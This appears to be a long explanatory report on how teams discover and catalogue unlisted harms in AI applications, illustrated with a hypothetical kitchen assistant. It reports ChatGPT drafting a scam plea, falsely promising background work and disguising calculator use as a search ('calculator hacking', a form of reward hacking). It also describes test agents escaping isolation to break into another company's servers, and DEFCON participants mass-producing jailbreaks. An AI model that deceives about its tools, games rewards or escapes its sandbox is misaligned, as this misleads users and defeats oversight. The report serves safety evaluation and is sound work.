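Some harmful replies come from harmless questions. One participant described a model's replies when asked in English and Chinese whether long use of a mobile phone affects eyesight. In English, it said the user's vision would inevitably be ruined, and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A dataset of harmful requests wouldn't include this question. Another participant found that a model that is safe in any single language may fail when a sentence switches between several.

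Users also have purposes that developers didn't plan for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes problems that OpenAI found in real ChatGPT conversations. One user was interested in a girl and wanted to make her cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly aggressive tactics. Another asked for help with a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway.

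OpenAI already had rules that applied to both conversations, one against negativity towards individuals and one against misuse such as scams. An unforeseen purpose can therefore lead to a listed harm in a way the list doesn't describe. The team may still need new tests, because a fraud test written with a professional criminal in mind might not include a distressed person asking for a gift card.

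### Parts that pass their own tests

An application can fail even when its parts work as their developers expected. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where the epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and confidently described a different earthquake. When the user objected, it replied that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area.

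A test of the search tool might check that it returns relevant pages, and a test of the model might check that it reports those pages accurately. Both tests could pass while the application still causes harm because the model treats old pages as current. This would matter most to someone deciding whether to leave a building. A tester could find the problem by asking the complete application about an event from the past hour.

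### Harms that build up over a conversation

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 19 of whom tested only single exchanges. Some harms can't appear in a single exchange. In a mild example from Sheahan, each of ChatGPT's replies would have looked fine alone, but it ended eight in a row with the same question about whether to continue, until the user told it to stop.

Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background and given delivery times. It later replied that it couldn't do the work. A judge who read only the first promise might have found it helpful.

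In a third case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. Nobody could have spotted the misunderstanding from the code alone, and it became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

The kitchen assistant could cause a harm like this through its menus. One recipe for tuna steak is harmless, but if the assistant suggests tuna every day to a pregnant user, she may take in too much mercury. Judges who assess one recipe at a time would approve each one and miss the harm.

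### Side effects of changing a model

Developers often modify a model after testing it, for example to correct a fact or remove some knowledge. They then check whether the change worked, but it may also have altered behaviour that seems unrelated. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a method for finding such side effects without listing them first:

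1. The original and the modified model reply to the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic.
2. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes a difference between the two models.
3. Another language model gets this description and replies to new prompts on the topic. Without knowing which model wrote each reply, it scores which of the two the reply fits better.
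4. The researchers keep the description if these scores separate the two models better than chance.

The last two steps guard against false findings, since a language model can find a pattern in almost anything. The researchers tested 200 descriptions for each modified model. If the two models didn't differ, about ten descriptions would pass an ordinary 5 percent test by chance. The researchers therefore used a stricter procedure, which aims to keep false findings to about 5 percent of the descriptions that pass.

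They first tried the method on differences they had created by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona. The method identified the persona in all four runs for each of 36 personas, even though it used only prompts unrelated to the persona. They then applied it to three real modifications of open models. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Modification | Personality and values (135 topics) | Prompts that may draw out stereotypes (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
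| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

After the researchers changed ten facts in Meta's Llama 3 8B, the model began to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. At least one edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains part of this effect. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test made up of yes-or-no questions about a model's personality and values had shown almost no change.

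Removing knowledge of Harry Potter made another model leave more blanks and state more falsehoods when prompted about other people and things. The effect was mild, since the scoring model, given one reply from each version, could tell them apart at most 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some side effects were beneficial. For example, the model trained on another model's reasoning rejected harmful ideas more consistently than before.

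Pope and colleagues caution that the findings depend on the prompts, and that the method can miss rare failures because it compares typical replies. A description can also pass the test without being right in every detail. The models in the study are small and old by current standards, but the kitchen team could use the same procedure when its supplier releases a new model. The team would supply cooking questions, and people would decide which differences could harm a cook. In the study, each description cost about nine US cents to produce and test.

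### Searching by the user's mood

Sheahan's method starts from how users react. Language models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. They group similar problems so that researchers can see patterns.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, which affect how much the search can find. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2 percent of these contain a violation, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The search would find 100 conversations with violations and 4,900 without, and would miss the other 950 with violations.

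This is still useful for finding unlisted harms, because the search needs no description of the harm and one clear example can be enough to start an investigation. To check the method, OpenAI used it to compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The language models making the comparison weren't told what to look for, but they found differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. Newer language models also detected problems more accurately. On a test set with severity ratings from human experts, GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1.

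The method is weakest when the person harmed doesn't react in the conversation. A cook who falls ill two days after dinner may never mention it to the assistant. Excessive flattery, a fault of GPT-4o covered in a later section, may even improve the user's mood. When the victim is someone else, finding the harm depends on luck. Sheahan calls the gift-card case a "fortunate catch" because the system flagged it only after misclassifying the pleas in the draft message as signs of the user's own distress.

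The search also uses conversations that have already taken place, so by the time it finds a harm, some users have experienced it.

### Calculator hacking

Deployment simulation allows a similar search before release. An unreleased model answers past users' messages, and an automated audit looks for unlisted misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues tested this audit on calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser as a calculator and disguises that use. This behaviour appeared in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

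For example, if a cook asked how long to roast a 3-kilogram turkey, the model might type "3 × 40" into the browser and present the result as something it had looked up. A judge who checked only the arithmetic might find nothing wrong, but the cook would believe the time came from a published source, when the model had supplied the 40 minutes per kilogram itself.

OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. It was the only significant new form of misaligned behaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 models they studied. Their audit found the behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's announcement says in places that the method found calculator hacking before release, but the paper describes the audit as retrospective and says it "would have" found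 the behaviour.

The result shows that old conversations can reveal new misbehaviour, because the new model may respond to the same request in a way the old one never did. It is weak evidence about how sensitive the audit is, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

### A prediction that nothing new would appear

One prediction the researchers registered for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of 0.00286 percent or higher. They then audited about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after the model's release.

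The threshold assumes that the audit detects any new kind with at least ten cases and that there are at most ten new kinds. A behaviour at exactly the threshold rate has about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is therefore no more than 5 percent.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the prediction. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the assumption that the audit never overlooks a behaviour with ten or more cases. If it overlooks half of such behaviours, it would find nothing half the time even when a new kind of misbehaviour is present. The researchers could test the assumption by planting invented misbehaviours in the data and counting how many the audit finds, much as Pope and colleagues did with personas.

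The prediction was also narrow, covering misaligned behaviour such as deception but not new kinds of prohibited content or effects on users that appear later. Even a rate just below the threshold would mean more than 28,000 cases in a billion replies.

In simulation before release, the new model writes only one reply in each conversation. Testers could therefore also easily miss a habit that becomes harmful over eight replies, such as repeatedly asking whether to continue.

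### When the test does the damage

A risk list usually covers what a system might do to its users and the public after release. Testing creates other risks, because testers may switch off safeguards, give an agent powerful tools and set it tasks that encourage it to break rules. If the kitchen team uses a live account to test whether its ordering feature buys too much, the assistant could place a real order for 400 chickens.

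In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking skills reached the systems of real companies. In one case, agents that were supposed to stay in an isolated environment found an unknown flaw in the software connecting that environment to the outside, gained access to the internet and broke into another company's servers. The developers were testing whether the agents could hack, and the test itself harmed an outside company.

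OpenAI has since described stricter precautions in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors. The company isolates such models more strictly during development, encrypts stored copies and monitors everything the models do, including their written reasoning. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it.

Simulated tools, like those in OpenAI's simulation of coding work, also reduce the danger. Williams and colleagues argue that letting an unreleased model act on live systems would defeat the purpose of the test, since the model could leak information or cause damage while they were trying to predict whether it would. But simulated tools protect outsiders only if the agent can't get out of the simulation, so the team also needs to isolate the agent.

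### Estimating how many kinds of harm remain unseen

Ecologists counting species also have to judge how many they have not yet found. If a week of trapping moths in a forest keeps turning up species that nobody has caught before, there are probably many more to find. The list is probably close to complete once every moth trapped belongs to a species already caught dozens of times. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has applied this reasoning to software testing by treating different behaviours of a program as species. A red team can treat kinds of harm the same way, using how often new kinds appear to judge whether many remain to be found.

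Suppose the kitchen team's testers have reported 120 findings of 14 kinds. Six kinds appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other five account for the remaining 108.

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen once, *f*₁, by the number of findings, *n*:

**chance that the next finding is new ≈ *f*₁ / *n* = 6 / 120 = 5%**

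This works because if the team removed one of the 120 findings at random, its kind would be missing from the other 119 only if it was one of the six findings whose kind occurred once. There is therefore a 6 in 120 chance that the removed finding would have been of a new kind to someone who had seen all the others. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which uses a related method to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge hasn't yet appeared in its outputs, describes items seen only once as "near misses" because they almost escaped notice.

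Chao's estimator addresses a different question, how many kinds are still missing. It also uses *f*₂, the number of kinds seen twice:

**unseen kinds ≥ *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂) = 36 / 6 = 6**

The team should therefore expect at least about 20 kinds in total. The formula assumes that each kind turns up at random, with its own average number of appearances λ in a sample of this size. The chance of seeing that kind zero, one or two times is then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these chances over all kinds gives the expected values of *f*₀ (the number of unseen kinds), *f*₁ and *f*₂. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of λe^(−λ) can't exceed the sum of e^(−λ) times the sum of λ²e^(−λ). So *f*₁² ≤ *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, and dividing by 2*f*₂ gives Chao's formula. It is a lower bound because any number of very rare kinds may be missing from the sample.

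A third method, from Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new kinds further testing will reveal. If the team collects another 60 findings, half as many as before, the first two terms of its formula give ½ × 6 − ¼ × 3, or about two new kinds. The later terms are negligible if each of the five common kinds has appeared at least ten times. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the method works well until the new sample is larger than the original, but can then become unstable.

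These estimates are rough with only 120 findings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate:

error ≤ 1 / *n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4 / *γ*) / *n*)

Here *γ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With *n* = 120 and *γ* = 0.05, the guarantee allows an error of up to 47 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 52 percent. That range covers the worst case across all possible mixes of harms, and a common approximation gives roughly 0 to 11 percent. Chao's figure for the minimum number of unseen kinds can also change quickly. If the next finding repeats a kind seen only once, *f*₁ falls to 5, *f*₂ rises to 4, and the figure drops from 6 to about 3.

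### Why the estimates fail when the testers change

The guarantee assumes the findings are independent draws from the same distribution. For the kitchen team, this means the chance of a finding being of a given kind is the same for every finding, regardless of what the team found before. Red teaming breaks this assumption in several ways.

If home cooks produced the first 120 findings and an allergy specialist joins for the next round, she may report five new kinds of harm in her first hour. The 5 percent estimate was based on the home cooks' findings and didn't predict hers. New instructions can have the same effect because their wording changes which attacks succeed, as an earlier section showed. Fixing the assistant between rounds also changes the distribution of findings.

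When testers share their results, their findings are no longer independent. If they copy a colleague's trick, one kind of harm dominates the log, and the share of findings that are the only one of their kind falls. If they follow a rule against reporting duplicates, every kind appears exactly once. *f*₁ then equals *n*, and the formula gives a 100 percent chance that the next finding is new, however long the team has been testing. Microsoft advises testers to read one another's entries to avoid duplicate work, which is sensible for finding harms but makes the data unsuitable for this estimate.

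A team that wants to estimate the unseen harms could reserve one group of testers who work separately, keep the same instructions and report every case, including repeats. The estimate would cover only harms that this group could find with those instructions, so it would leave out any they couldn't recognise. It also wouldn't measure how severe the unseen harms are.

### New harms and new names for old ones

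All these estimates depend on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing reasoning to machine-learning systems in use, treats this definition as a key step. Suppose one of the kitchen team's common kinds is "leaves a natural toxin in the food", with ten findings about ten different plants. If the team counted each plant as a separate kind, the number of kinds seen once would rise from 6 to 16. The estimated chance of a new kind would rise from 5 to about 13 percent, and the estimated minimum number of unseen kinds from 6 to about 43, even though the assistant's behaviour hadn't changed.

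A sceptic could therefore object that many "unlisted" harms are old ones with new names, especially if testers earn money or prestige for novelty. A tester who has already reported an output about raw chicken can report one about raw duck as a separate discovery. Some evidence supports this objection. One participant whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, were rewordings of the same ones.

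Calculator hacking is a harder case because pretending to have searched arguably falls under another of OpenAI's categories, "lying about tools", which covers a model that misstates a tool's output or invents results. But the model does use the browser, and the number the browser returns may be correct, so a judge looking for invented results could pass the reply. A separate category lets the company count the behaviour and check whether a fix has worked.

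The researchers at OpenAI had the opposite incentive to a tester who earns a bounty, because their prediction would succeed if they found nothing new. They therefore set rules in advance for deciding whether a behaviour was new. It counted as new only if it didn't fit any of the 20 existing categories under a written rubric, and the procedure included an independent review of each candidate.

The kitchen team could use a simpler version of this check. Someone with no stake in the answer gives the tester's output to the judge for the closest existing entry, then runs the existing tests to see whether they would have found the problem. If the judge marks the raw duck as undercooked and the poultry tests already include duck, the finding is a repeat. If the judge catches it but no test would have produced it, the harm is already on the list and the tests have a gap. The judge for undercooked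 poultry would not flag the kidney beans, and no question about chicken would have revealed them, so they are a new harm.

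## How does a new finding become an entry on the list?

Suppose a tester of the kitchen assistant plays a user who wants to lose weight before a wedding. On Monday she asks for a light lunch and mentions that she is skipping dinner. On Tuesday she asks for something lighter. By Thursday the assistant is praising her discipline and has planned a day's food that is far less than an adult needs, although every recipe is safe to cook and eat.

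This conversation is one row among hundreds in the testers' spreadsheet. Microsoft advises red teams to send stakeholders a short report after testing, with the top issues, a link to the raw data and the plan for the next rounds. The report brings the finding to someone who can act on it, but the team still has to turn the finding into an entry that others can test.

### Reproducing the finding

A tester can rerun a long conversation in two ways. She can restore the saved conversation up to the last message and have the assistant regenerate only the final reply, or she can start a new conversation, send the same messages and let the assistant answer each one afresh. Suppose the first method gives another dangerous menu in 14 of 20 attempts, and the second gives a dangerous plan in 6 of 20. The assistant probably fails more often in the restored conversation because its meagre menus from earlier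 days are already there. Users start with a new conversation, so the team records the second result, 6 of 20, or 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 15 to 52 percent.

Some organisations set a minimum rate at which a reported fault must occur. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty takes reports of safety problems specific to AI. Anyone who reports that an attacker's text can hijack an agent has to show that the attack works at least 50 percent of the time. Such a minimum saves reviewers' time, but a few attempts can't show whether a fault meets it. If a fault occurs in 40 percent of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has about a 37 percent chance of seeing it five times or more. The food-restriction finding would probably miss a 50 percent minimum, but dropping it for that reason would be a mistake, because a severe harm matters even if it occurs in only 30 percent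 of attempts.

### One case or a class?

To find out how far the problem extends, the tester changes one detail at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Dangerous plans in 20 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Original, with a wedding as the reason | 6 |
| A boxing weigh-in as the reason | 7 |
| No reason given | 5 |
| All four days requested in one message | 0 |

The user's reason seems to make little difference, but spreading the requests over several days matters, perhaps because the assistant checks each day's menu separately and never adds them up.

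In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure case (one input that a model gets wrong) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause). Their program groups cases into modes automatically. For each failure, a language model describes the error, and other software converts the question and the description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures end up close together. Without the descriptions, the questions would be grouped by topic, and a model can get two questions about chicken wrong for unrelated reasons. The program then finds dense clusters and leaves out isolated failures. To describe a cluster, a language model is given a few typical failures, plus some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs show where the problem stops, as the single-message request does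 for the kitchen assistant.

The same program decides where to look for more failures. It scores each line of questioning by its failure rate so far, plus a bonus for lines it has hardly tried:

**score = failures / *n* + β × √(ln *N* / *n*)**

Here *n* is the number of tests in that line, *N* is the number across all the competing lines, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose β is 0.5 and a team has run 40 tests on wedding diets, with 10 failures, and 4 tests on fasting, with no failures. Wedding diets score 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and fasting scores 0 + 0.49 = 0.49, so the next test is about fasting. Huang and colleagues used the program only on questions whose answers it could verify. A kitchen team would have to replace the answer key with a judge, and the judge's errors could form their own clusters.

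The risk list ranks harms, so two findings with the same cause need separate entries if the harms differ. The assistant that suggests tuna every day to a pregnant user and the one that plans too little food both fail to account for what they suggested earlier, and one repair might fix both. But the damage, the people at risk and the rule for recognising the harm are different in each case. The team should write two entries and record the shared cause in each, because grouping findings by cause is useful for repairs.

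### Why "unsafe cooking advice" does not cover it

The closest existing entry is "unsafe cooking advice", which the team defines as instructions that leave food likely to make someone ill through undercooking, contamination or a natural toxin. The judge for that entry correctly passes all four of the tester's menus, because anyone could eat them safely. Each of the entry's tests makes only one request, so the tests would not have produced the conversation either.

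The team could broaden the existing entry to "unsafe food advice" instead of writing a new one, but little of it beyond the name would be useful. A food-safety specialist who knows how long to boil kidney beans may not know how little a person can safely eat, and a filter on cooking times can't stop a menu with too little food.

### From definition to regression test

The definition has to say what the harm is, and the harm criterion has to let a judge decide whether a single conversation contains it. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia built a safety dataset of 34,248 prompts and exchanges. Its guidelines gave each category a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples of texts easily mistaken for the harm. For food restriction, such examples would include suggestions for light lunches for someone who eats dinner with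 her family, and a plan for Ramadan with full meals after sunset.

Nvidia's annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to decide. The researchers could later treat these texts as safe for a permissive filter or as unsafe for a strict one. The kitchen team could use the label when a user plans one meal a day and doesn't say what else she eats. If judges mark 14 of 200 conversations as harmful and 9 as unclear, the rate is 7 percent if the unclear ones count as safe and 11.5 percent if they count as harmful. The team should report both rates.

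A clinician would judge severity and would probably rate it high, because prolonged restriction can damage the heart and worsen an eating disorder. To estimate likelihood, the team searches 10,000 recent conversations and finds four in which the assistant helped with such a plan. That is 400 in a million, with a confidence interval from about 110 to 1,020. The earlier estimate for unsafe cooking times, 640 in a million, falls within that interval, so likelihood alone can't rank these two harms. The team ranks food restriction higher because of its severity.

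The entry then needs an owner with the authority to change the product. Without one, a finding can stay in the spreadsheet unfixed even when everyone agrees it is serious. The head of meal planning is a natural choice, but someone outside that group should decide when the problem is fixed.

For the measurement, the team writes 300 conversations that plan several days' food, with different users and reasons. The assistant gives a dangerous plan in 54 of them, or 18 percent. The repair is to keep a running total of the food in the conversation. If the total falls too low, the assistant stops planning and suggests that the user talk to a doctor. The team also writes 200 ordinary meal plans to check whether the repair makes the assistant refuse harmless requests.

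On the same 300 conversations, dangerous plans fall to 6, or 2 percent. Refusals of ordinary plans rise from 3 to 11 out of 200. The team then asks testers who know about the repair to write 200 new conversations. Of these, 16, or 8 percent, still produce a dangerous plan, so the entry stays open. Most of the 16 start a new chat each day, which resets the running total.

Finally, the team reruns the 300 conversations on each new version as a regression test. At a true failure rate of 2 percent, it expects about six failures per run. If it investigates at 12 or more, it has about a 2 percent chance of a false alarm on each new version, and about an 82 percent chance of noticing if the rate rises to 5 percent.

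The finished entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name and version | Dangerous food restriction, version 1.0 |
| Definition | Help with a plan for two or more days that contains so little food that following it could damage the user's health |
| People most at risk | People with an eating disorder, children, pregnant users, people with diabetes |
| Harm criterion | Harmful if the assistant supplies a plan with at least two days below the minimum in the dietitian's guideline, even if it adds a warning |
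| Not harmful | Light lunches for a user who eats dinner elsewhere; a religious fast with full meals after sunset |
| Unclear | One meal a day, with no information about other meals; a diet that the user says a doctor ordered |
| Known conditions | Requests spread over several days; no clear effect of the user's reason |
| Severity | High, according to a clinician |
| Likelihood | About 400 in a million conversations (110 to 1,020) |
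| Owner | Head of meal planning; the safety lead approves closure |
| Baseline | 54 of 300 conversations |
| Mitigation | Running total of planned food, which a new chat resets |
| Retest | 6 of 300 on the old conversations, 16 of 200 on new ones; ordinary plans refused, 11 of 200 |
| Regression test | The 300 conversations on every new version; investigate at 12 failures |
| Related entry | Too much of one food, which has the same apparent cause |
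| Status | Open |

The dietitian's minimum belongs in the judges' guidelines rather than in anything users can see, because someone with an eating disorder might treat it as a target.

### An "other" label and a frozen list

The tester found this harm because she could report anything. People who sort outputs into fixed categories need a way to report what doesn't fit. Nvidia gave its 12 annotators a list of 12 core categories, such as violence and harassment, and an "Other" label. Annotators who chose "Other" picked from suggested extra categories or described the problem in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these answers into nine new categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and unauthorised advice.

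The new categories also improved detection. The researchers trained two classifiers on the same texts with the same safe or unsafe labels, one with only the core categories and "Other" and one with the full list. The classifier with the full list was better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because the test data contained many harms, such as phishing and malware, that the core categories left out. Adding examples of refusals to the training data made up part of the difference.

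The nine categories were new to Nvidia's list but already known elsewhere, and each covered few examples. The suggestions may also have steered annotators towards some of them. One category, "immoral/unethical", is too vague for a risk list because two judges could apply it to very different texts. Free text provides candidate categories, but someone still has to define them.

An "other" label also depends on the annotator noticing that something is wrong. Nvidia told annotators to use it only for toxic text that fitted no category, and showed them a single prompt or one exchange at a time. They would probably have labelled a menu for one day of the wedding diet as safe. The kitchen team would need to show its annotators whole conversations and ask whether anyone could come to harm, even if the text doesn't look offensive.

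The list should stay fixed while a measurement is running. If the team adds food restriction halfway through 10,000 conversations, nobody will have checked the first 5,000 for it, and the count will be too low. A team that can add or drop categories after seeing results can also, even without meaning to, choose those that make the product look good. Annotators can keep using the "other" label, and the team can sort those answers afterwards. If a finding is severe, the team should repair the product right away, which it can do without changing what it counts.

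The team should then look for missing categories once the product is in use, as OpenAI's researchers did after the release of GPT-5.4.

### Reports from outside

Outsiders will find harms that testers and annotators miss. In August 2024, 495 people at the DEFCON security conference spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. Participants had been given set challenges the year before, but this time they could report anything that contradicted the model card, the document that describes what the model is for and how well it works. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *To Err is AI* that the organisers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious so that there would be plenty to contradict. Participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes.

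Judges asked whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. To save time, the judges ran quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They returned most reports to participants after the quick checks. The most common reason was that the participant had shown a single example of a known weakness, which proves little when a model's replies vary.

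Rejections discouraged participants, so the judges introduced $50 prizes for an interesting single example and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to collect the smaller prize, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. The early rejections and the later change frustrated one security engineer, but he learned to build systematic evidence and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues recommend that companies reward single examples within limits and design the process around systematic flaws.

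The software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. They also couldn't mark which replies they considered harmful, and McGregor and colleagues call a way to do this the most valuable feature to add. The reports also revealed a fault in the setup. When OLMo's safety filter detected a harmful request, it told the model to refuse instead of blocking the reply, and the model sometimes answered anyway.

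Outsiders can report that a model contradicts its documentation only if the documentation is specific enough. They can show that the wedding diet contradicts the kitchen assistant's public description if that description promises "meal plans for healthy adults", but not if it doesn't mention meal plans, although the harm is the same. A participant at DEFCON got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong. The broad wording of the model card seemed to permit legal advice, and the organisers changed the card to rule it out. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to protect responsible users, but it didn't stop the model from giving legal advice to anyone who hadn't read the card.

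They describe two ways to write such documents. A company can permit every use except those it names, and add to the exceptions when someone finds a new harm. Or it can permit only the uses for which it has evidence of safety, which covers harms nobody has thought of but gives less information about what a general-purpose model can do. They expect a combination to work best. They also suggest that a company without the expertise to judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it. By that rule, a kitchen team with no access to a dietitian should consider prohibiting weight-loss plans.

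Several of the event's organisers went on to work on reporting outside such events. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, recount how their community first argued for legal protection for good-faith researchers and for disclosure rules that cover safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. After DEFCON, the community set out the infrastructure and practices that outside reporting would need. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, and that organisations rarely pass on the reports they receive to others who need them.

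Their solution, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. This is useful because a flaw in one system often exists in others. If the food-restriction problem comes from the model behind the kitchen assistant, a fitness app on the same model may have it too. A reporter has to fill in six fields and may see up to 30, depending on the answers. The form asks at the start about child sexual abuse material, which it doesn't accept, and directs those reporters to the authorities. FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

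Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI's bounty covers safety problems outside conventional security, and its staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes. According to CyberScoop, the bug-bounty company HackerOne has written a framework that companies can use to promise legal protection to good-faith AI researchers. But Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is and don't promise to act on it. The bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for weapons-related jailbreaks require a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can't see the rules by which the companies grade their reports, so an outsider who reports a flaw may never learn whether it reached the company's risk list.

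### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, goes further than most company policies. Companies can voluntarily sign it as one way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. It might cover the company that supplies the kitchen team's model, but not the team itself.

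Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. When compiling this list, they must consider what they learn from monitoring the model in use, from serious incidents and from near misses. They then decide which of the listed risks are "systemic". Among other things, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Public mental health is one of the examples signatories must draw on, so a signatory could well consider food restriction, but it could then exclude that risk because much weaker models can also write a menu.

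The code requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours", but only as part of analysing a risk that the company has already identified. A company could meet this requirement by running open-ended tests for cyberattack risks without ever testing the model's responses about diets. Unfamiliar kinds of harm are more likely to reach the list through monitoring, for which the code suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties.

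As part of monitoring, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These terms offer evaluators more than the bounties Gleave describes, but they apply only to evaluators whom the company selects.

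If a model's involvement leads to serious harm, the company must send a first report to the authorities within a set period after learning of the involvement.

| Result | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

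A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the result is enough to require a report. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The tester's conversation isn't an incident because it harmed nobody. If a user of the kitchen assistant were hospitalised after following such a plan, and the supplier reasonably suspected that its model was the cause, the 15-day deadline would apply.

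The code also recommends that executives in charge of research or products be responsible for the risks, and that another executive, who is not involved in that work, monitor how they manage those risks.

### The cost of a longer list

Each new entry leaves less testing for the others. Suppose the kitchen team can judge 12,000 replies per release. With 12 entries, each gets 1,000 replies, and finding no harmful ones limits the rate to about 0.3 percent. With 40 entries, each gets 300, and the limit rises to 1 percent. More entries also produce more false alarms. If each entry has a regression test with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one per release is about 22 percent with 12 entries and 55 percent with 40. Teams that investigate a false alarm at every other release may start to ignore the alarms.

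Merging entries shortens the list but can hide a change for the worse. This could have happened if the team had broadened "unsafe cooking advice" to include food restriction.

| Entry | Conversations | Harmful, old version | Harmful, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe cooking advice | 9,500 | 190 (2.0%) | 152 (1.6%) |
| Dangerous food restriction | 500 | 20 (4.0%) | 50 (10.0%) |
| Merged: unsafe food advice | 10,000 | 210 (2.1%) | 202 (2.0%) |

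The merged rate falls slightly even though food restriction becomes two and a half times as common. A better way to save effort is to keep the entries separate, testing the severe ones on every release and the rest in rotation.

When a definition changes, the team can apply the old and new criteria to the same outputs. For example, version 2.0 of the entry might also count replies that encourage a user to skip meals, even if they contain no plan.

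| Version of the assistant | Criterion 1.0 | Criterion 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| New | 1.0% | 3.6% |

The new assistant is safer by either criterion. But a team that used criterion 1.0 on the old assistant and criterion 2.0 on the new one would see a rise from 2.0 to 3.6 percent and might withdraw the safer assistant. Scoring one or two releases with both criteria lets the team compare results from before and after the change. This takes little work if the team has saved the old outputs, because a judge can score them again. If the test conversations change too, the team also has to run the old assistant on the new conversations, which it can do only while it still has access to the old model.

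With version numbers, readers can tell when it is safe to compare results. The EU code requires companies to include them in their safety frameworks and model reports, with a date and an explanation of what changed and why. A team can do the same for every entry on its list. An entry could move from 1.0 to 1.1 when the team corrects wording or adds an example, and to 2.0 when the change could alter a verdict. Each result should then include the versions of the criterion, the judge and the test conversations.

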